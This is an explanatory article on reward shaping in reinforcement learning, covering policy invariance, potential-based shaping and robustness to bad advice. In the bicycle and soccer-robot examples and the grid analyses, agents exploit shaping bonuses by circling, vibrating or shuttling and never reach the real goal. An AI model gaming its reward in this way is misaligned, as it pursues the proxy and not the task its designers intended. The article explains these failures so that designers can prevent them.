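# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: policy invariance, faster learning from advice, and robustness to bad advice

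## Reward shaping and the three goals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. In reward shaping, the designer of a task adds extra reward during training, usually for steps that look like progress, so that the program needs less experience to learn the task. The idea is older than reinforcement learning, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces it to B. F. Skinner's work in the 1930s on operant conditioning, the study of how reward and punishment change an animal's behaviour.

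People who use reward shaping want three things from it. The behaviour that was best in the original task should still be best after the extra reward is added. Helpful extra reward should speed up learning. Misleading extra reward, which is hard to rule out when a person or another program supplies it, should do little or no lasting harm.

### How a reinforcement learner works

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for every step of delay. The agent is the program that picks the actions, and its policy π is the rule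 it uses to pick them.

An agent that receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has a return of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every state. There may be several optimal policies, for instance when two routes to a goal are equally short. Many algorithms look for one by estimating action values. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on, and Q*(s, a) is the same quantity for an optimal policy. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the highest Q* in each state.

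Sarsa is one of the simplest ways to learn these values. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in s′ and picks its next action a′. It then corrects its old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket holds the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that uses the reward just received. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes at once. (The name spells out the ingredients: state, action, reward, state, action.) Q-learning differs in a single term. It uses the value of the best next action, whichever action the agent actually takes:

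Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory actions, while Q-learning estimates the value of always taking the action that currently looks best.

Both algorithms need the agent to keep trying actions that look inferior, since an action it never tries keeps its initial estimated value. The agent usually does this through ε-greedy exploration, picking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. In a task with finitely many states and bounded reward, the estimates converge to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. For Sarsa, exploration must also decrease to zero over time.

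### Sparse reward, and what shaping adds

A reward function can define a task by giving 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Such a reward, called sparse, is easy to write but hard to learn from. If all value estimates start at 0, every temporal-difference error is also 0 until the agent first reaches the goal, so it learns nothing before then. The first success changes the value of only the last move. The move before it gains value on a later visit, and the changes spread back towards the start by roughly one move per successful episode. (An episode is one attempt at the task, ending at the goal or at a time limit.) In a common test for shaping methods, a 20-by-20 grid with start and goal in opposite corners, even the shortest route takes 38 moves.

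*NFQ2.0* (2025) describes a control engineering task in which a learner must swing up a pole attached to a moving cart and keep it balanced. When the cost function marked only the goal area, the learner took many episodes to find it, and one run did not find it in 300 episodes. A cost function that guided the learner towards the goal sped up learning substantially. So did adding a single demonstration of reaching the goal to the training data, which suggests that the obstacle was finding the goal. Larger tasks can require enormous amounts of experience. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, which used 180 years of play for each day of training.

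Shaping gives the learner something to go on in the meantime. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the shaping reward. In the Sarsa update, r + F takes the place of r, and everything else stays the same. A move in a promising direction now changes the agent's estimates long before it reaches any goal. F comes from advice, meaning any outside information about what to do, such as a reward function, an estimate of how valuable each state is, a preferred action or a whole policy. Bahrpeyma stresses that F counts only in training and that the designer still judges the finished agent by R alone. The definition of F does not guarantee that an agent that does well on the shaped reward will also do well on R.

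### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case of disagreement is in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. It learned with Sarsa(λ), a variant of Sarsa that spreads each correction back over the agent's recent steps. In the first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

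Some rough geometry shows why riding in circles earned so much reward. On a circle of radius 50 metres far from the goal, the bicycle gets about 100 metres closer during one half of the lap and moves the same distance away during the other. If every metre of approach earns the same reward and there is no penalty for moving away, ten laps earn as much as riding a kilometre straight to the goal, and the agent can earn more by continuing to circle. The policy was therefore good when measured by R + F, although it was worthless when measured by R.

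Later papers often change where the bicycle circles. In the original account it rides in circles around the start, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has it circling the goal, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) has it riding in small circles near the goal. The mechanism is the same in each version. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also retells the case of a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

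One response is to avoid shaping. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* quotes a warning, familiar from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, against using the reward signal to convey prior knowledge about how to do a task, because an agent rewarded for subgoals may collect them and never reach the real goal. The warning is sound, but avoiding shaping means giving up faster learning. Most research on shaping has tried to keep the extra reward and make it safe. The classic method, potential-based shaping, restricts F so that no loop can raise the agent's total reward.

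### A four-cell example

The bicycle is too complicated to analyse by hand. Behboudian and colleagues use a much smaller task, a 2 by 2 grid. The agent starts in S, and the goal G is in the opposite corner. The agent can move in four directions, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of 1 for entering G and 0 for every other move. The episode ends when the agent enters G or after 100 steps. The discount factor γ is 0.3, which is unusually low, so rewards more than a few steps away count for little.

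The agent's best plan is to go from S to either middle cell and then to G. Entering G from a middle cell is worth 1. From S, one step further back, the plan is worth γ × 1 = 0.3.

Now add advice. A bad expert pays 1 for every move away from the goal, which in this layout means a move from a middle cell back to S. Behboudian and colleagues feed this advice to methods that process it before use, among them dynamic potential-based advice, which learns a potential from it. Adding the payment straight to the task reward is cruder, and a little arithmetic gives the result. An agent that shuttles between a middle cell and S collects 1 on every second step. Starting from the middle cell, its return is

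1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) = 1/(1 − 0.09) ≈ 1.099

Going to the goal is still worth 1, so shuttling is now the better policy. The limit of 100 steps cuts the sum short, but the missing terms are far too small to change this. An agent that learns this shaped task perfectly never reaches G, so its return in task reward is 0.

A good expert instead gives a reward of 1 for every move towards the goal. For each reward, the table shows the optimal values of the three moves that matter.

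| Move | Task reward only | Bad advice added | Good advice added |
|---|---|---|---|
| From S to a middle cell | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| From a middle cell to G | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| From a middle cell back to S | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.48 |

With good advice the agent still prefers G, and by a wider margin than before, but this depends on the low discount factor. An agent that returns to S can collect the bonus for leaving S again, just as the bicycle agent could be rewarded twice for the same progress. From a middle cell, going back and forth for that bonus is worth γ/(1 − γ²), while going to the goal is worth 2. The value of going back and forth is 0.33 at γ = 0.3, exceeds 2 once γ is above about 0.78, and reaches 4.7 at γ = 0.9. Advice that is correct in every cell can therefore also keep the agent from the goal if the designer simply adds it to the reward.

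Making the advice smaller is only a partial fix. If the bad expert gives a reward of c per move instead of 1, shuttling yields a higher return than reaching the goal whenever c is greater than 1 − γ². At γ = 0.3 the limit is 0.91, so a reward of 0.9 would not harm the optimal policy. At γ = 0.99, a more common setting, the limit is about 0.02. The safe size depends on the discount factor and on the shape of the loops that the task allows, and the designer of a large task seldom knows all the loops.

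### Policy invariance

The goal of preserving optimal behaviour has a strict form and a looser one. The strict form, exact policy invariance, holds when the original task, M, and the task with the shaping reward added, M′, have the same set of optimal policies. *ELLA* (2021), which describes a method for shaping with language instructions, splits this into two conditions, that shaping must introduce no new optimal policies and that it must retain all the old ones.

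The four-cell grid shows why both conditions are necessary. If the bad expert gives a reward of exactly 0.91, shuttling from a middle cell is worth 0.91/0.91 = 1, the same as going to the goal. Every policy that was optimal before shaping is still optimal, but shuttling forever is now optimal too, and a learner that breaks ties at random may settle on it.

The looser form is invariance in the limit. The advice may distort the agent's choices early in training, but its influence fades to zero, and the agent converges to a policy that is optimal for the original task. Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction in a classification of published methods, ranking exact preservation of the optimum above recovery in the limit, and guarantees of only approximate optimality below both.

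Exact invariance means that the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original task, whether or not a given algorithm finds them. Invariance in the limit depends on the course of training, so it holds only if the learner converges and the influence of the advice vanishes. The difference matters when training stops early. On an exactly invariant task, the agent has been training toward the right target throughout, even if its estimates are still poor. If the advice has only half faded, the agent's current policy may still depend on it, and more training at that same level of influence may not correct the policy.

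### Good advice, bad advice and speed

The goal of faster learning applies only to good advice, so "good" must be defined independently of whether the advice speeds up learning. Otherwise, every method would meet the goal by definition. Behboudian and colleagues use "good" and "bad" as relative terms, and call advice good if one would expect it to help, for example because it rewards optimal actions more often than others. In what follows, good advice favours optimal actions more often than not, and bad advice favours suboptimal ones.

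This definition concerns how often advice is right, so good advice can contain mistakes. In the 20 by 20 grid, Behboudian and colleagues use an expert that gives a reward of 1 for any move right or down. The goal is at the bottom right, so nearly all of these moves are optimal. But the expert also rewards moving right into the wall along the right-hand edge and moving down into the wall along the bottom edge. If such a move leaves the agent in place, as in the smaller grid, 38 of the 798 rewarded combinations of cell and action are useless. The advice is about 95% correct, so it is good by the definition, but adding it directly to the reward would still reward the agent for moving into a wall and staying in place.

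Speed-up is how much less experience a learner needs with advice than without it to reach a given performance. Performance here means return in task reward. There are several ways to measure speed-up, and they can rank two methods differently.

The most direct way to measure learning speed is to count the episodes a learner needs to reach a fixed threshold, but the result depends on the threshold. Suppose one learner reaches 80% of the best possible return in 50 episodes and 100% in 550, while another takes 200 episodes to reach 80% and 300 to reach 100%. The first is four times as fast at the lower threshold but only a little more than half as fast at the higher one. Episodes also vary in length. In the four-cell grid, an episode can last anywhere from 2 to 100 steps, so two learners with equal episode counts may have used very different amounts of experience.

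A learning curve plots performance against training time, and the area under it summarizes all of training without requiring a threshold. Behboudian and colleagues plot the number of steps in each episode. For their grid tasks, where the agent should reach the goal quickly, a lower curve is better, and the area is the total number of steps the agent has taken. For their cart-pole task, where the agent must keep a pole upright for as long as possible, a higher curve is better. However, the area depends on where the experimenter stops the plot, and a long flat stretch at the end can obscure a large difference at the beginning.

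Behboudian and colleagues also use the area under the learning curve to choose each algorithm's settings. In the four-cell grid, they tried four learning rates. Plain Sarsa has one rate to set, while the methods that learn from advice have two, which allows up to sixteen combinations. The extra combinations give these methods more opportunities to produce a good curve by chance. Bahrpeyma therefore asks for comparable tuning budgets, an unshaped baseline, and enough repeated runs to tell a real gain from luck.

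Theorists instead use sample complexity, the amount of experience that suffices, with high probability, for an algorithm to find a policy within a stated distance of the optimum. A bound on it covers every task that meets the theorem's assumptions, whereas a learning curve covers only the tasks tested. However, such bounds are often far above what a learner needs in practice, so a better bound does not by itself prove that a learner is faster. Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, observe that formal results of this kind are scarce for shaping, and prove some for particular choices of shaping reward. Bahrpeyma similarly finds that the theory as a whole has established when shaping leaves the solution unchanged, but offers much more limited results on when it makes the solution easier to find.

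### Robustness to bad advice

A method can resist bad advice in a weak sense or a strong one. The weak sense, eventual recovery, means that the agent still reaches an optimal policy for the original task, however long it takes. The strong sense, bounded slowdown, limits how much extra experience the agent needs because of bad advice. If a learner without advice needs N steps to reach some level of performance, a learner with bad advice must reach it within N + B steps, where the method's designer can state B beforehand. B can be a fixed number of steps or a multiple of N.

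An agent in the four-cell grid might follow the bad expert for 50 episodes, shuttling until the time limit in each, before it discovers the goal and goes there in every later episode. By then it has taken 5,000 steps on a task that can be solved in two. This counts as eventual recovery, and it still would if the agent took 50,000 episodes to discover the goal. A guarantee of bounded slowdown with B = 1,000 would rule out both cases. The distinction matters little for a simulated grid, but a physical robot wears out, and its operator will want to know the size of the delay.

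Invariance implies the weak form of robustness with almost no further assumptions. If M′ has exactly the same optimal policies as M, then any algorithm that is sure to solve M′ ends with a policy that is optimal for M, whatever the quality of the advice. Invariance in the limit includes eventual recovery by definition. Neither kind of invariance quantifies the delay, because neither refers to how much experience the learner uses.

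Experiments can at least measure the delay in particular tasks. Bahrpeyma recommends that anyone who claims a method tolerates inaccurate guidance should test it with a deliberately misleading signal and check whether performance degrades gracefully. The four-cell grid with its bad expert is such a test. It can reveal a method that never recovers and show how long recovery took in that grid, but it cannot establish a B that holds for other tasks.

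Behboudian and colleagues set three slightly different goals. A shaping method should accept an arbitrary reward function as advice, leave the optimal policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good. The advice can be arbitrary because people find it easier to say "go right or down" than to give a consistent numerical value for every state. They do not list robustness separately because they treat it as part of invariance. They expect bad advice to slow learning and require only that an invariant method eventually converge to the optimal policy, so a method can meet all three goals however much bad advice delays it.

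## Why the three goals can conflict

Bahrpeyma calls faster learning and an unchanged objective "often competing requirements". They conflict for two reasons. First, a learner has to act on advice before it can tell whether the advice is right in order to benefit early. Second, a designer who does not know how a task works cannot safely turn every kind of advice into a reward.

### Optimal policies and learning time

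Exact invariance does not limit how long learning takes. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, distinguish convergence to the right policy from speed of learning, and their theory covers only convergence. They use potential-based shaping, in which a function called the potential assigns each state a number and the agent receives the discounted change in that number as extra reward. For a three-state task, they calculated the value of all four deterministic policies under several potentials. One potential was deliberately misleading, with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward. Under it, the best policy stayed the same, although its value fell from 0.90 to −5.05. This calculation involved no learning, so it doesn't show how long learning would take.

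Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much learning can vary while the objective stays practically the same. Their agent crosses a 9 by 9 grid, divided by a line of lava with a single gap, and sees only a 7 by 7 area of it. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the shortest path around the lava. Over ten runs each, the average area under the success curve, which can range from 0 to 1, was 0.56 without shaping, 0.45 with the straight-line potential and 0.84 with the shortest-path one. The drop to 0.45 was within the noise, and the gain to 0.84 was barely statistically significant. The gain from the shortest-path potential was clearer with a 5 by 5 view, where the area rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

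### One pull of a two-armed bandit

Gaining from good advice conflicts with resisting bad advice even in a task with one state and one decision. Suppose an agent in a two-armed bandit chooses once between two actions, or arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and an adviser recommends one of them. The agent follows the advice with probability q and otherwise pulls the other arm. Its expected reward is q if the advice is right and 1 − q if it is wrong.

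An agent that ignores the advice has q = 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5, whether the advice is right or wrong. At q = 0.9, its expected reward is 0.9 if the advice is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. The two expected rewards always add up to 1, so any gain from right advice is matched by an equal loss from wrong advice. The better arm is the same for every q, so the optimal policy never changes, and policy invariance does not protect the agent from bad advice.

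If the advice is right with probability p and the agent follows it with probability q, the agent's expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The agent should always follow the advice if p is above one half and never follow it if p is below. But it has to know which side of one half p is on. Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) point out in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* that a learner generally cannot know in advance whether its advice is good.

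With more pulls, the agent can learn which arm is better. If the rewards are fixed, the first pull reveals this, and bad advice wastes at most one pull. If the rewards are noisy, finding out takes more pulls. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) studied how favouring one arm affects a learner's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with always pulling the best arm. With two arms and n pulls, the worst-case regret when the first arm is best, multiplied by the worst-case regret when the second is best, must be at least about n, up to a constant factor. Over 10,000 pulls, a learner that favours neither arm can therefore keep both regrets near 100. A learner that wants a regret of only 10 when its favoured arm is best must accept a worst-case regret of about 1,000 when the other arm is best.

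This added regret arises because the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. Lattimore contrasts this with a setting in which the learner sees the rewards of all actions in every round. There, it can favour one action with very little added regret relative to the others.

Tasks with many states show a similar trade-off. Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, give a learner predictions of the optimal action values and a setting λ, below 1, that controls how much it explores without relying on them. Their bound on regret under arbitrary predictions grows in proportion to 1/√λ. If the predictions never understate the value of an optimal action, a second bound applies, with one part that shrinks in proportion to √λ and another that depends on how many inferior actions the predictions overrate. Dividing λ by 100 therefore cuts the first part of the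 second bound tenfold but raises the bound for arbitrary predictions tenfold. Lattimore's result proves that every algorithm must make this trade-off in noisy bandits, but these upper bounds do not prove the same for tasks with many states. Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, prove a related trade-off for a single run through a task that changes over time. They also show that a learner can do better if it sees the adviser's value estimates and not just the recommended actions.

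### Arbitrary advice as a reward

The goals can also conflict because of the reward itself. When the transition probabilities are unknown, no method can accept advice in any form, deliver it as added reward, and still guarantee exactly the same optimal policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, without further assumptions about the task, only potential-based added reward is certain to preserve the optimal policy. A reward of 1 for every move right or down is not generally potential-based.

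Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. In the four-cell grid, rewarding correct moves preserved the optimal policy at γ = 0.3 but changed it at γ = 0.9. A designer who knew the transition probabilities could check this beforehand, but could often also compute a good policy directly.

The designer therefore has to give something up. Potential-based shaping restricts the form of the shaping reward. Policy invariant explicit shaping accepts arbitrary advice, but uses it to bias the choice of actions instead of changing the reward. It reduces this bias to zero over time, so it achieves invariance only in the limit.

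### A lock with ten steps

The bandit example makes the conflict look worse than it often is, because the agent can gain no more from right advice than it loses from wrong advice. A contrasting example is an invented lock that takes ten moves, each left or right. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences earns a reward. The figures that follow are calculated for this lock and are not experimental results.

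These locks are a standard hard case in the theory of exploration. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces them back at least to Koenig and Simmons and describes a version in which Q-learning, started from zero estimates, searches at random until it finds the whole correct sequence. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a lock to prove that the experience needed by simple exploration such as ε-greedy can grow exponentially with the number of steps. It also proves a bound for learners with a guide policy, but only under an assumption about the guide's quality.

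Suppose that an adviser recommends one full sequence. The table gives the average number of episodes up to and including the first success.

| How the agent uses the advice | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and searches at random | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Follows it for ever | 1 | Never succeeds |
| Follows it for 50 episodes, then searches at random | 1 | 1,074 |
| Alternates advised and random episodes | At most 2 | About 2,048 |
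| Follows it in a random tenth of episodes | 10 | 1,138 |

Following advice only for the first C episodes adds C episodes to the search if the advice is wrong. This is bounded slowdown with a fixed B, and at C = 50 it lengthens the search by about 5%. Alternation doubles the search time if the advice is wrong, so its B is a multiple of N. Following the advice in a tenth of the episodes makes learning about a hundred times as fast if the advice is right and 11% slower if it is wrong. This trade-off is favourable because right advice saves about a thousand episodes, while each test of it takes one.

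How much time good advice saves depends on how badly the agent would explore without it. If the agent can see when it has made a wrong move, the lock has only 38 combinations of situation and action, 20 on the correct path and 18 after a mistake. An agent that remembers what it has tried and heads for an untried combination in every episode needs at most 38 episodes. Good advice would then save at most 37 episodes, while following wrong advice for 50 would more than double the time to success. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives general guarantees for planned exploration of this kind, with regret that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps.

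### Where the lock is too simple

Real advice is often partly right, but a single wrong move in the lock spoils the whole sequence. An agent can allow for mistakes by following each recommended move with probability 0.9 and making the opposite move otherwise. It then needs about 3 episodes on average if every move is right, 26 if one is wrong, 232 if two are wrong and 2,091 if three are wrong. Advice with seven correct moves out of ten is good by the earlier definition, yet here the search takes twice as long as it would with no advice. Following each move with probability 0.7 reduces the average to about 450 episodes with three wrong moves, but increases it from 3 to 35 with perfect advice.

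Partly right advice has helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, used a task where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and fetch a box. They divided a working advice policy into eight sub-skills and replaced one or two of them with random actions. With one of their methods, most of the damaged versions still led to high returns within about 1.5 million steps, while a learner without advice stayed near zero. Random actions are a mild error, though, because an agent moving at random near a key may still pick it up, whereas a rule that strongly favors a wrong action gives it no such chance. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a seemingly harmless rule, to go up whenever on a ladder, made learning much worse in a simple environment without threats.

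Noise makes it harder to decide when to stop following advice. If the lock opened only one time in ten even for the correct sequence, an agent that tested right advice once would discard it with probability 0.9. It would need 22 tests for a 90% chance of seeing the advice work, and 44 for a 99% chance. An agent that alternates would never discard the advice and would succeed after about 20 episodes on average. Satsangi and Behboudian acknowledge a similar risk in one of their algorithms, which can drop a good expert because of one bad sample.

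Comparing past results can mislead an agent that is still improving. Suppose that following the advice always earns a return of 0.6, while the agent's own policy improves steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 500 episodes in which it is used, then stays at 1. The policy overtakes the advice after 300 of these episodes, but its average return does not catch up until episode 625. A rule that favours the higher average will keep choosing the advice, so the agent may never get the practice it needs to overtake it.

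In the lock, an agent that stops following advice immediately does as well as one that never had any, but a neural network may not, because the advice has already changed its weights. Kadkol and Wong pretrained networks on the actions of their damaged advice policies. The agents started well by copying the advice, but their return fell almost to zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps. By 2 million steps, agents whose advice had one damaged sub-skill had recovered to only about 0.4 to 0.7, where the highest possible return was about 1. The more successful method gave every action in a situation the same starting value, based on how well a copy of the advice policy did from there. The starting values therefore showed which situations were promising without favoring any action, and these agents did not collapse. Both methods kept using the advice to explore, so the comparison isolates the effect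 of the starting weights. Even the agents that collapsed ended above the learner without advice, so the advice was useful overall despite the mistakes they had to unlearn.

Finally, counting episodes doesn't show how much harm each failure does. A wrong sequence in the lock uses up one episode, but a physical robot may break if it makes a wrong move. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, 23% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava without shaping. The straight-line potential raised this to 53% without speeding up learning. The shortest-path potential did speed up learning, but with the smaller view it also raised the share of early episodes that ended in lava from 19% to 43%.

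## Potential-based shaping and its proof of policy invariance

In potential-based reward shaping, or PBRS, the shaping reward for a move from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in the potential Φ:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A designer might set Φ to minus the distance to the goal, so that F rewards the agent for approaching the goal and penalizes it for moving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell) proves that if F is potential-based, the shaped task M′ has the same optimal policies as the original task M, whatever Φ the designer chose. It also proves that any other F makes the agent prefer a worse policy in at least one task. The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and a discount factor below 1. It also covers undiscounted tasks (γ = 1) in which every policy eventually reaches a final state where the agent stays and earns nothing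 more.

### Why the optimal policies stay the same

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Its discounted total of shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on its first step and loses γΦ(s₁) on its second. It gains γ²Φ(s₂) on the second step and loses it on the third. Every state between the two ends cancels in this way, which makes this a telescoping sum, and what remains is

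γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent continues forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Shaping then adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, whatever route the agent takes. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so this amount is the same for every policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the analogy with physics that gave the method its name: the energy needed to move an object through a conservative force field depends only on the end points.

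The same argument gives the action values. If the agent starts in s, takes action a and then follows a policy π, its path begins in s whichever action it takes. Shaping therefore changes the value of every action in s by −Φ(s):

Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

This holds for every policy, and so for the best one:

Q′*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state doesn't change which action has the highest value. It also doesn't break or create ties, so the policy invariance is exact.

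Ng, Harada and Russell's own proof of this direction uses the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values of the actions available one step later:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max_b Q*(s′, b)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and both add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b (Q*(s′, b) − Φ(s′))]

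The terms R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaped reward R + F, so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. When γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q* − Φ must equal Q′*.

Because the identity holds for every policy, shaping also preserves the difference in value between any two policies. If a policy's value is 0.1 below the optimum in the shaped task, it is also 0.1 below the optimum in the original task. This is useful because learners often stop before they reach an optimal policy.

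### Why a loop cannot pay

Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* use a row of four states leading to a goal to show how a plain bonus differs from a potential. Rewards are undiscounted, each move gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right, stepping right and then back left earns a total of (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. The agent can repeat this without limit, so it does better by never reaching the goal.

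With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, the agent still receives 3 extra for each move right, but it now loses 3 for each move left. A step right and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping. Likewise, a bicycle agent with a distance-based potential would lose as it rode away from the goal whatever shaping reward it had earned riding toward it.

Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero. With discounting they generally do not. For a loop of k steps that starts and ends in s, the telescoping sum gives

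γ^k Φ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ^k)Φ(s)

This is positive if Φ(s) is negative. With Φ(s) = −10, γ = 0.9 and a loop of two steps, the agent receives 0.19 × 10 = 1.9 in shaping reward by going round once. Unlike in the bicycle example, no policy can increase its total return by looping, because an agent that starts in s and never stops receives a discounted total of 10 in shaping reward on any path. After the loop, the remaining shaping reward is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 when discounted to the start, and 1.9 + 8.1 = 10. The loop only changes when the agent collects part of this fixed amount. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. Single steps in a cycle can give large shaping rewards.

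### The four-cell grid with a bad potential

In the four-cell grid from Behboudian and colleagues, with γ = 0.3 and a reward of 1 for entering the goal G, a bonus of 1 for every move back to S made moving in and out of S better than reaching G. A designer who mistakenly believed that returning to S was good could also express that belief as a potential, with Φ(S) = 1 and Φ = 0 in the other three cells.

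The agent then receives 0.3 × 1 − 0 = 0.3 for moving from a middle cell back to S. When it leaves S again, it receives 0.3 × 0 − 1 = −1. The table shows the shaping reward for each move and the value of the move if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

| Move | Value without shaping | Shaping reward for the move | Value with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a middle cell to G | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
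| From a middle cell back to S | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| From S to a middle cell | 0.30 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| From S into a wall | 0.09 | −0.70 | −0.91 |

From a middle cell, both values are the same as before. An agent that goes back to S gains 0.3 at once but loses 1 a step later, which is worth 0.3 after discounting. The two cancel, leaving the 0.09 it earns by reaching the goal two steps late. In S, both values have fallen by Φ(S) = 1, so the agent still prefers a middle cell to a wall. An agent that starts in a middle cell and shuttles to S and back forever now earns 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.027 − 0.027 + … = 0.

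The size of the potential doesn't affect the optimal policy. With Φ(S) = 1,000, the agent would gain 300 for going back to S and then lose a discounted 300, whereas the plain bonus for the same move was harmless only below 0.91. But an agent that has just started learning will learn of the gain before the loss, so a bad potential can slow its learning. For simple learners, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the initial value estimates.

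The cancellation requires Φ(s′) to be multiplied by γ, the task's discount factor. Suppose the designer leaves γ out, using F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and sets Φ(S) = 2. Returning to S then gives a reward of 2, and leaving S gives −2. The −2 comes a step later, so it is discounted to −0.6, and an agent that starts in a middle cell and moves in and out of S collects 2 − 0.6 + 0.18 − … = 2/1.3 ≈ 1.54. This is more than the 1 for reaching the goal, so the optimal policy has changed.

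### What the necessity proof claims

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the other direction of the theorem. For every shaping reward F that is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original. A proof can construct such a task in each of two cases.

In one case, two actions, a and b, lead from the same state s to the same state s′, but F is larger by Δ for a. In a task where both actions always lead from s to s′ and the task reward is Δ/2 higher for b, the agent should choose b, but in the shaped task a is better by Δ/2.

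In the remaining case, F depends only on the two states. Choose a state z where the agent ends up and stays. We can assume that F(z, z) = 0, because adding a constant to the reward of every step changes all endless returns by the same amount. Now try the potential Φ(s) = −F(s, z). If F were potential-based, this choice would reproduce it. Since it is not, there must be two states x and y for which the formula fails, and then

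Δ = F(x, y) + γF(y, z) − F(x, z)

is not zero. Δ is the difference in shaping reward between going from x to z by way of y and going there directly. Construct a task in which the agent has to choose between these two routes, and let the task reward favour the route with less shaping reward by half the size of Δ. Adding F then reverses the agent's preference.

For the bad expert's bonus in the four-cell grid, the construction takes x as a middle cell, y as S and z as G. The bonus is 1 for the move from x to y and 0 for the other two moves, so Δ = 1. In the task where this bonus does harm, the agent can jump straight from S to G, and the direct route from the middle cell is worth 0.5 more than the detour. This task differs from the grid, where a small enough bonus does no harm.

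The theorem therefore shows that every other form of F is unsafe in some task, though it may be safe in many others. Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes take the result to mean something stronger, that all useful shaping must be potential-based. The theorem also covers only rewards that depend on s, a and s′, so potentials that change over time, for example, need a separate proof.

Partial knowledge of the transitions may not be enough to make any other form of shaping safe. Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows that certain transitions are impossible, such as diagonal moves in a grid, but knows nothing else about the task. They prove that potential-based shaping with bounded potentials is still the only safe additive form, provided that the possible transitions include what they call distinguishing actions: whenever two different states can follow a given state, there are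 two different actions that could lead to them, so in some task the agent can choose between them. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because an agent with only one action in every state would have nothing to decide, and any shaping reward would be harmless.

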